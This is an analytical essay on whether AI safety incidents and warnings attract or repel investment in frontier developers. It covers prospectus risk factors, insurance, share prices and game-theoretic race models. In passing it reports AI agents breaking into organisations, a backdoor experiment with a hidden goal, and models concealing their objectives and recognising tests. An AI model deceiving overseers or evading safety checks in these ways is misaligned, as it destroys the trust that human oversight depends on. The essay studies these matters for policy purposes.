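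Fear of AI attacks can also create demand for AI defences. Anthropic made this argument in November 2025, when it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an attack on roughly 30 targets. It wrote that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. A year later, Anthropic cited the same attack in its prospectus as an example of what could go wrong, according to NDTV Profit.

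OpenAI's search for past incidents shows how defensive spending can follow a safety signal. OpenAI spends about $180 million a year on the AI models that search its records. But while chips are scarce, those used to check old agent runs aren't available to train new models, so defensive spending could both raise investment in AI and slow training.

Governments may invest in AI, or make it easier for others to invest, because they fear a rival state. Hindustan Times reports that US officials worry more powerful Chinese AI would increase China's military and political power, and that the Trump administration uses this worry to justify light regulation. Proof that AI agents can break into networks could strengthen that fear. The best-known planned investment is the $500 billion for Stargate, which OpenAI presented in January 2025 as a way to secure American leadership in AI. Stargate came well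 before the incidents of 2026, so it shows rivalry attracting money without a safety signal.

A government that believes a model is dangerous may also restrict it. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities at issue minor, and that dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal. President Trump's support for the industry didn't depend on believing the warnings. By September he was dismissing them, saying that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen.

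Finally, warnings can attract money through safety research. Anthropic has argued since its early years that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as doing theory. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave a version of Claude a secret goal and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove it. The experiment required a model capable of deception. Amodei also hopes that commercial strength will help Anthropic influence the rest of the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). On this view, each new danger gives Anthropic another reason to raise money.

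When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, it named safety research as one use of the money. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If safety received the same share of all computing power not used to serve customers, it received about 4 cents of each dollar spent on computing power. That figure understates the cost of safety work if researchers need a frontier model, because somebody has to pay to build it. But customers and rivals respond to the whole model, however little of the spending went to safety. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO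 push*.

### Michael Burry's charge

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the collapse of the US mortgage market before 2008, thinks the warnings serve the companies that issue them. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing, he called the executives' appeals for a slowdown self-serving. The Greek news site Dnews relays his four reasons:

- Chatbots won't become general AI, so there is nothing to slow down.
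- Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown favours the companies already in front.
- Stock market listings need hype, and claiming to be powerful enough to be dangerous creates it.
- Companies can present a slowdown they can't prevent as their own choice, now that their listings seem to be slipping.

Agents well short of general AI had already broken into several organisations, so there was something to slow down even if Burry is right about chatbots. His point about competitors is stronger, because openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a rule that held everyone back could protect the leaders' prices. Some investors suspected a "technological OPEC" that would let companies spend less on data centres and charge customers more. However, Amodei later proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help with research, and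 that rule would hold back the leaders first.

The timing is consistent with the charge about hype. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing. Three days later, it published an essay arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI published a similar post within a week, on the same day it announced its own filing. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb rejects the charge of hypocrisy and points out that Anthropic knew about the filing when it wrote the essay. So the timing was deliberate, or at least not an oversight, as Burry would also say.

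Burry's point about delayed listings fits OpenAI but not Anthropic. OpenAI was going to delay its listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), published the day before Burry's post. Anthropic went ahead with its listing about ten weeks later. Burry also has a financial interest, because he has bet against some AI companies.

Defenders of the warnings can reply that issuing them has cost people money. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the alarm in September, left before his equity vested, according to an NDTV report that month. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its listing, when the shares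 had already been sold.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than Thomas's post, because Coxon gave something up and Thomas only said he would. Neither shows what the executives believe. The decision to withhold the model does involve the executives, but a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as salesmanship, though a listed company still cares about its reputation.

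Burry's charge is about motives, but the capital loop depends on what investors do. A warning could persuade them that AI is worth owning or frighten them off, whether or not it was sincere.

### How harm can drive money away

Investors who think an accident could ruin a company should pay less for its shares. An investor who expects to sell a share for $100 in five years and wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay $62 today. If they also think there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that leaves shareholders with nothing, they would pay $56, about 10 per cent less. That discount would be a real cost to a company selling $100 billion of shares, but it would be hard to detect in the price because valuations vary so much. Estimates of Anthropic's value in October, for example, differed by a factor of thirteen.

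The risk of human extinction worries researchers most, but it may have no effect on the price of AI shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so investors gain nothing by selling AI shares and buying something else. They have a financial reason to worry about lawsuits, bans and lost customers, but these are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

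Lenders should care more about danger than shareholders do, because lenders get the same interest however well the company does. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. But nothing ties this rating to the safety of its models. A young company with about $900 billion of purchase commitments could get the same rating even if its product were harmless.

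Insurers have reacted more visibly. CSIS cites a report in The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they can get, but it has little data on either for AI. It also can't see which models a customer uses or how well the customer controls them. If one widely used model failed, thousands of customers might claim at once, so the insurer couldn't rely on most of them going a year without a claim.

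This matters less to frontier developers than to their customers. OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. But the settlement was little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June. An ordinary company that gives an AI agent access to its customers' records doesn't have such reserves, and its contract with the developer limits how much it can recover from the developer. Specialist insurers will sell it AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million.

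CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be right, but AI exclusions can't explain much of what happened in 2026. Most existing policies still cover AI, so the exclusions will reach customers only as they renew, and many insurers have secured the option to exclude AI without necessarily using it. An insurer's decision therefore takes perhaps a year to affect a customer's.

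Lawsuits take time as well. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the week of Anthropic's listing, about four months after the attack. A coalition of state attorneys general had opened a wider investigation of OpenAI in June, before the attack. Even a large penalty might not reduce training much, but the uncertainty could deter investors who have to decide before a case ends.

Delaying a listing holds back money much sooner. WGCU reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's listing after the Hugging Face incident, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) connects the decision to mounting safety risks. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety signal delaying a frontier developer's access to investors' money. But sceptics think OpenAI had financial reasons to wait. It was losing far more than Anthropic, and it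 would have had to publish its accounts in a prospectus.

Customers can hold back too, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the US government. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic lost these government customers over a safety limit it had set, not over a harm. Its run rate still grew ninefold between the end of 2025 and October.

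### Better AI, less of it

Customers might also buy less AI because it has improved. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is worth more per use. But to get that value, the company has to give it more access to data and more freedom to act, so a break-in does more damage. Choi writes the company's profit as:

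profit = (*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

Here *α* is how widely the company deploys AI, *d* is its security spending, *θ* is the AI's capability and *μ* is how well the company has organised itself to use AI. The first two terms are the benefit of deployment minus the trouble of reorganising work around it. The fraction *α*/(*α* + *d*) is the chance of a break-in, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a break-in is *λαθ*, where *λ* is large if the company's controls let an intruder get far.

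The company picks *d* and *α* to maximise profit. For a given deployment, the best security spending is:

*d* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1)

This holds when *λθ* is at least 1. Putting it back into the profit formula gives the best deployment:

*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

One more unit of capability changes deployment by 1 − √(*λ*/*θ*), which is negative when *θ* is less than *λ*. In that range the extra damage outweighs the extra productivity, so the company responds to a better model by using it less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. The numbers below are illustrative, with *μ* set to 5.

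| Capability (*θ*) | Deployment, weak controls (*λ* = 4) | Security spending, weak controls | Deployment, strong controls (*λ* = 1) | Deployment with no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| 16 | 6 | 42 | 14 | 21 |

With weak controls, a rise in capability from 1 to 4 cuts deployment by a third and doubles security spending. Deployment returns to its starting level only when capability reaches 9. With strong controls, deployment rises throughout. A company can strengthen its controls by giving each AI agent access only to what its task requires. If it does this well enough, extra capability no longer means extra damage, and the paradox disappears.

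This model could represent an incident such as the Hugging Face attack as an increase in customers' estimate of *λ*. If companies using AI with a capability of 9 had believed that *λ* was 1 and learned that it was 4, they would cut deployment from 9 to 3, reducing developers' sales. Their security spending would rise from 2 to 5 for each unit of deployment, but the total would fall from 18 to 15 because they would have less AI to protect.

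Choi claims that the model applies where capability and access rise together, not that they always do. Some evidence suggests that many companies are in this position. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22 per cent applied access controls consistently. Choi acknowledges that the surveys don't show whether better models get more access.

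Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, so the paradox can't have been the main influence on its sales. Perhaps its models are capable enough that the productivity gains outweigh the damage, or perhaps customers underestimate the damage. If they do, a serious break-in at one large customer could quickly change how much many others spend, since most pay by use. Anthropic would be especially exposed if that customer was one of its largest. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers without long-term contracts brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

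### What share prices did

Economists usually measure investors' reactions to bad news with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict the return for the days around the event, and subtract this from the actual return to get the *abnormal return*. An event study of the July incidents cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's shares, because neither company had listed. The studies of AI share prices described earlier, such as the one by Borri and colleagues, measured responses to new models, so their results concern capability, not failure. Alphabet and SpaceX own frontier developers and did have listed shares, but both have large businesses besides AI.

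Indices give only a rough picture of July. Chip shares had peaked on 22 June, almost three weeks before the height of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have started their decline. The Nasdaq kept rising until 6 October, through all of the summer's disclosures, so there was no lasting retreat from technology shares as a whole. But an index could hide a fall in shares of the companies most affected, or a rise in shares of cybersecurity companies if investors expected the attack to increase spending on defence.

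The reaction to September's call for pacing is easier to interpret. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3 per cent, and those of Micron, Intel and SK Hynix by more than 5 per cent. Suppliers of electricity and data-centre equipment were also among the biggest losers. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which spend enormous sums on data centres, rose on an otherwise very bad day for technology shares.

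This pattern is a problem for the theory that warnings work as advertising. If investors had taken the executives' fears mainly as proof of how powerful the next models would be, they should have expected more demand for chips. Instead, they seem to have taken seriously the possibility that the industry would build less. That could be good news for the companies paying for the data centres, because they would keep more of their cash.

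But these are raw one-day price changes, not abnormal returns, and they don't show that investors believed the safety argument. Dnews relays the Wall Street Journal's interpretation that investors already doubted whether the industry could find enough electricity and money for its plans. An investor with those doubts would sell chip shares on hearing that executives wanted to slow down, whatever their reason. The fall in chip shares didn't reduce chip sales, since Nvidia later reported record revenue for the quarter.

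### Reading the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October is unusual because it offers shares while describing how the company's product could kill people. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (28 per cent), compared with about 38 of 277 (14 per cent) in SpaceX's prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had included a mock version of the risk factors in September, in which a company couldn't guarantee that its products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic used similar wording in the actual prospectus, writing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

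The risks the company chose to describe are more interesting than the length of the list, which is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). US law requires them to, and shareholders can't later accuse a company of hiding a risk that it described in its prospectus.

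Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A careful developer can therefore lose money because of a careless one, which gives Anthropic a financial reason, apart from any belief about safety, to want rules that bind its rivals. Comparing a developer that had an incident with one that didn't could also miss much of the damage, because the incident may have harmed both.

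Anthropic also warns that safety signals may become less reliable. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. They have got better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result", and that test results are harder to trust when models recognise that they are being tested. Investors who wait for incidents before worrying might then see fewer incidents while the danger grew.

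Anthropic warns that the insurance industry's combined capacity may not be enough to cover a catastrophic incident. It calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says the returns are unclear, but doesn't say how much it spends on that work.

Alongside these risks, the prospectus presents more autonomous AI as the way to stay in business. In thezvi's reading, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. thezvi also complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that he saw a governance problem, because Anthropic wants money to build systems that act more independently and admits that its safety work may not keep up.

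Shareholders who dislike this can do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. The company is also a *public benefit corporation*, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to pause when shareholders would rather it didn't, but shareholders who wanted a pause couldn't force one and could press for it only through the share price.

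In late September, Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that ordinary investors had "every reason to question" whether Anthropic could keep growing if its models misbehaved. When the shares went on sale in November, the company priced them above the planned range, and they opened 34 per cent above that price. Its valuation of $1.5 trillion was a quarter below the $2 trillion it had sought in September, but technology shares had fallen in the meantime, which could explain the difference. The prospectus listed few dangers that Anthropic hadn't already described in public, so the strong demand is little evidence of how investors would react to a new one.

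### Separating danger from revenue

Frontier developers raised about $122 billion in November, soon after the worst series of incidents in the industry's history. That total doesn't show whether danger attracts or repels money, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had also just grown from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express. A company growing that fast could raise a record sum even if its incidents had cost it tens of billions of dollars in investment.

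Comparing the two companies provides a little evidence about whether warnings repel money. OpenAI had the more serious incident, but its run rate grew by 77 per cent in the third quarter, while Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent. If customers punished developers for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI should have grown more slowly. Investors did treat OpenAI worse. It cut its funding target and delayed its listing, while Anthropic raised more than ever. But both differences have ordinary commercial explanations, because customers liked GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI was losing far more money.

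A better test would use many incidents and look at the days around each disclosure. Incidents often become public months after they happen, as when Google confirmed in September that its models had made breaches in May. By then the model has usually been on sale for a while, or is an old prototype, so the disclosure is news about harm without a product launch on the same day. The effect on the developer would be:

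effect = change in its share price − change in the share prices of similar companies without an incident

This still combines two reactions, because the disclosure may reveal both danger and skill. One could separate them by comparing incidents that were about equally costly but not equally impressive. Suppose one developer's agents escape by discovering unknown software flaws, and its shares fall by 3 per cent. Another developer's agents escape because staff left a test environment open to the internet, and its shares fall by 6 per cent. If shares in similar companies fall by 2 per cent both times, the incidents' effects are −1 and −4 percentage points. The 3-point difference is the value investors place on evidence of skill. In this example, danger attracts some money, but not enough to offset the harm.

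Two incidents would be too few to draw a conclusion from, but OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so a study could soon have enough cases. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so price data is available too. Choosing comparison companies would be difficult because other AI developers may lose value if investors expect tighter rules for everyone, or gain value if investors expect customers to switch to them. A study would need a second comparison with companies outside AI to detect losses shared by the whole industry.

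Researchers could not infer the effect on training from even a precise estimate of the effect on share prices, because Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying for the data centres it will use in 2027. They would have to follow the same companies' orders for another year or two and compare them with what each company had planned before the incident.

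## What game-theoretic models say about money and hidden progress

A developer that takes a warning seriously still has to guess what its rivals will do. If it stops training and they don't, it could lose customers while making the world hardly any safer. Game theory studies choices like this, whose results depend on what others choose. Its main concept is the *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still leave everyone worse off than a different set of choices would.

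### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises its model, in which each team has a fixed capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest performance builds the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

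Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. Both teams know that one of them is ahead by Δ. The team behind can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's, and that is worth doing if:

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.5 results in a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 in a 90 per cent chance. Teams take enormous risks when they learn they are close, but can be more careful when they learn they are far apart. Armstrong and his co-authors found that when the teams are hostile enough, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, so secrecy would be safer.

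Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins, however small its lead. In their own model, better performance only improves a developer's chance of winning. The *decisiveness* of the race is how much a small lead improves that chance. Secrecy is safer only in very decisive races. In less decisive ones, cutting corners gains a developer little, and public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is often safer. When they also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, the danger grows because developers that are behind cut more corners and everyone is tempted to rely on others' safety work.

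The competition between frontier developers doesn't look very decisive so far. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both companies have plenty of customers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all broken into other organisations, so the danger doesn't come only from whoever is ahead. Both facts favour the revised model. But it still treats the race as a single contest between developers whose capabilities are fixed at the start, so they can't improve their position by spending money or respond when a rival slows down.

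### Safer for everyone, but not chosen

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that respond to each other over many rounds. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to win a large prize. An unsafe one works *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Developers that finish together share the prize. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned more.

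Suppose *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe winner takes. An unsafe winner finishes in two-thirds of the time, so its prize is worth 150 a round before allowing for the setback. These are a developer's average gains if the prize is large enough to ignore everything else:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
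| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30. Yet each developer gains by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

Mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual recklessness when 50 > 75(1 − *p*), which means the risk *p* must exceed 0.33. Safe conduct spreads only if it has the higher average payoff in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe developer there averages 25 and an unsafe one 112.5(1 − *p*), so the risk must exceed 0.78. The general formulas for the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the population drifts towards unsafe conduct. A warning that raised developers' estimate of the risk from 0.4 to 0.7 would make safety much more valuable to them as a group without changing what they do.

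At a risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets a payoff of 45, less than the 50 it would get by being safe too. Two developers that trusted each other to be safe would then have no reason to cheat. At a risk of 0.6, they would still have a reason to cheat, so talking wouldn't be enough and they would need an enforceable rule.

These thresholds apply when the prize is close. When it is far away, gains along the way matter more, and safe developers do better, as do those that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This resembles the difference between the revenue and expectations channels. A developer that depends on this year's customers has more to lose from being caught cutting corners, while one whose investors expect a huge prize within a few years has more reason to hurry. Han and colleagues find that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some distant races,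 though their measure of welfare covers only the developers' gains.

The models' weak point is the assumption that developers copy conduct that succeeds. The main examples use 100 developers that can see which conduct succeeds, but only a few companies train frontier models, and none has yet seen a race end. People also may not behave as uniformly as the simulated developers do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which safe work advances a company by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5, and compares human players with frontier language models. The language models followed more extreme policies than the humans.

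### When more money makes a race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the number of companies, and the effect reverses at a critical number.

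The winner alone gets the prize, but a catastrophe hurts every company. Suppose *n* companies are equally likely to win a prize worth *V*, and a catastrophe with probability *d* costs each of them *L*. On average, the arrival of AGI is then worth this much to each company:

(1 − *d*)*V*/*n* − *dL*

As *n* grows, each company's share of the good outcome shrinks, while its loss from the bad outcome stays the same. At the critical number of companies, the two sum to zero. Above it, companies race even though they expect to lose from AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This may help explain a puzzle raised in *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025). Standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty makes investors wait, yet the United States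 and China are accelerating.

A simplified version, with invented numbers and simpler equations than a full model would need, shows why money changes direction at the same point. A company with resources *R* puts a share *a* of them into speed. It then has a chance of *Ra* per year of reaching AGI, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is *a*. The prize is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every company 1, and companies discount the future at a rate *r*. In equilibrium, a little more speed neither helps nor hurts a company, which requires:

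*r*(1 − 4*a*) + *aR*[(*n* − 1) − (3*n* − 1)*a*] = 0

The first part is about time and the second about beating rivals. With three companies, both parts are zero when *a* is one quarter, so *R* has no effect on risk.

With two companies, each gains from AGI on average, so they benefit from reaching it sooner. Poor companies face a long wait and put a larger share of their resources into speed to shorten it. Rich companies will reach AGI soon anyway, so they can put more into safety. With six companies, each loses from AGI on average, so they benefit from delay. Poor companies hold back slightly to prolong the wait. When companies have more money, AGI arrives soon whatever any one of them does, so winning matters more to them than delay.

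The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and compares resources of 0.1 and 1 per company.

| Companies | Risk at arrival, few resources | Risk at arrival, ten times as much | Average wait, few resources | Average wait, ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6 years | 7 months |

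In this version the critical number is 2 + *V*/*L*, so a prize five times as large as the loss would raise it from three to seven. Counting today's frontier developers isn't enough to apply this result, because nobody knows how large they think the loss would be.

The risk here is also measured at the point when AGI arrives, and it can fall while the danger over the next few years rises. Suppose a safety signal frightened investors and two companies lost 90 per cent of their resources. The risk at arrival would rise from 21.4 to 23.9 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe within five years would fall from about 19 per cent to 5, because AGI would probably take much longer. That delay would be valuable to anyone who expects safety research outside the companies to improve in the meantime.

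Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases total speed and risk. Limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them could therefore be safer than restricting everyone's computing power. Because resources are set outside the model, a company doesn't attract more by advancing or lose any by having an accident, which limits the model's use for studying feedback.

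### How far rivals follow one careful developer

According to the Harris School's account of the model, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to being slower and safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a less hopeful result for three developers trying to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets the share that is best for all three together. If only one developer adopts that share, the other two slow down only partway.

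The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe in this example from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. If developers keep racing but must each devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent. Gan therefore expects September's White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to do little to slow developers.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and infers from this how strongly they care about winning. The finding that competition explains most of the hurry partly follows from that inference. Still, the comparison between one careful developer and three doesn't depend on competition being exactly that strong.

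*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make a company delay deployment to let a rival experiment first and learn from the results. A warning from one developer's accident could make others wait too if they can learn from it before releasing anything similar, but a large advantage from being first encourages them to release sooner.

### Racing and pacing against a moving threshold

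In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without such an agreement.

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the better model is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both developers' profits. The *hazard* λ is the rate at which disasters happen; a hazard of 0.1 a year means about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster over one year. The hazard may be constant or may rise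 as capability gets further ahead of safety.

A developer's profit grows with its own capability *A*₁ and shrinks with its rival's, *A*₂:

profit = exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the profit of a developer racing alone grows at 50 per cent a year. If both developers race, each one's profit grows at 20 per cent a year, the difference between α and β.

Now let the two start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. If they pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any danger. If they race, profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them. With a discount rate *r*, the value of each path in multiples of current yearly profit is:

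pacing = 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

racing = 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when:

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, pacing is worth more than racing only when the hazard exceeds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit, while racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard is 0.05 and 4 years if it is 0.15.

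This comparison shows what the two developers would prefer if they could choose together. It doesn't show whether racing is an equilibrium, because each developer chooses without controlling the other. Suppose the leading developer faces a rival that never slows down. The leader can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing down, since only the better model creates danger. But its rival's progress still reduces its profit, so slowing down reduces its growth by (1 − *g*)α, not the smaller (1 − *g*)(α − β). The leader has a reason to slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example.

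| Hazard in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the developers' current positions. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

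A safety signal that raised both developers' estimates of the hazard from 0.05 to 0.08 would not change their behaviour. One that raised them to 0.15 would make pacing possible, but each developer would still race if it expected the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples from this middle region, a developer with a small lead would lose only 1.5 per cent of its expected profit if it slowed down until its rival caught up and the rival then didn't slow down. That loss is enough to make it race from the start. A reason for both to expect pacing, such as a public agreement or a threat to race if the other does, could lead them to pace.

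If capability becomes more profitable, α rises and developers need a greater hazard before they slow down. Faster safety research lowers both hazard cutoffs, because developers then give up less growth by pacing. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. The model fixes the speed of safety research, but real developers can raise it by funding more. When the hazard rises with distance, a higher discount rate makes pacing harder to sustain, because developers care less about the greater dangers later in the race.

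### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6 Astra. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A developer that breaks an agreement to pace can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is one year, the secret lead equals six months of racing. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap unless the first developer slows down.

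The threat of a race therefore deters cheating less as the lag gets longer. With the same example values (α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3) and a constant hazard, these are the longest lags at which neither developer gains by cheating:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing openly | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | None |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 22 months |
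| 0.20 | 3.3 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | 2.9 or less | Any |

Pacing is worth 5 in every row. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is clearly better than an open race, but a developer that could hide its progress for two years would still cheat. It is also an equilibrium for both developers to race at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

This makes embedded evaluators useful even if they cannot stop a training run. If METR could tell OpenAI that Anthropic was still pacing, and tell Anthropic the same about OpenAI, each would have less reason to fear that the other had a secret lead. But the reports would have to come faster than METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic and have fewer redactions.

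More transparency doesn't always help. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each developer can stop only once, permanently, and may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, detecting a stop faster can at first make things worse, because each developer would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

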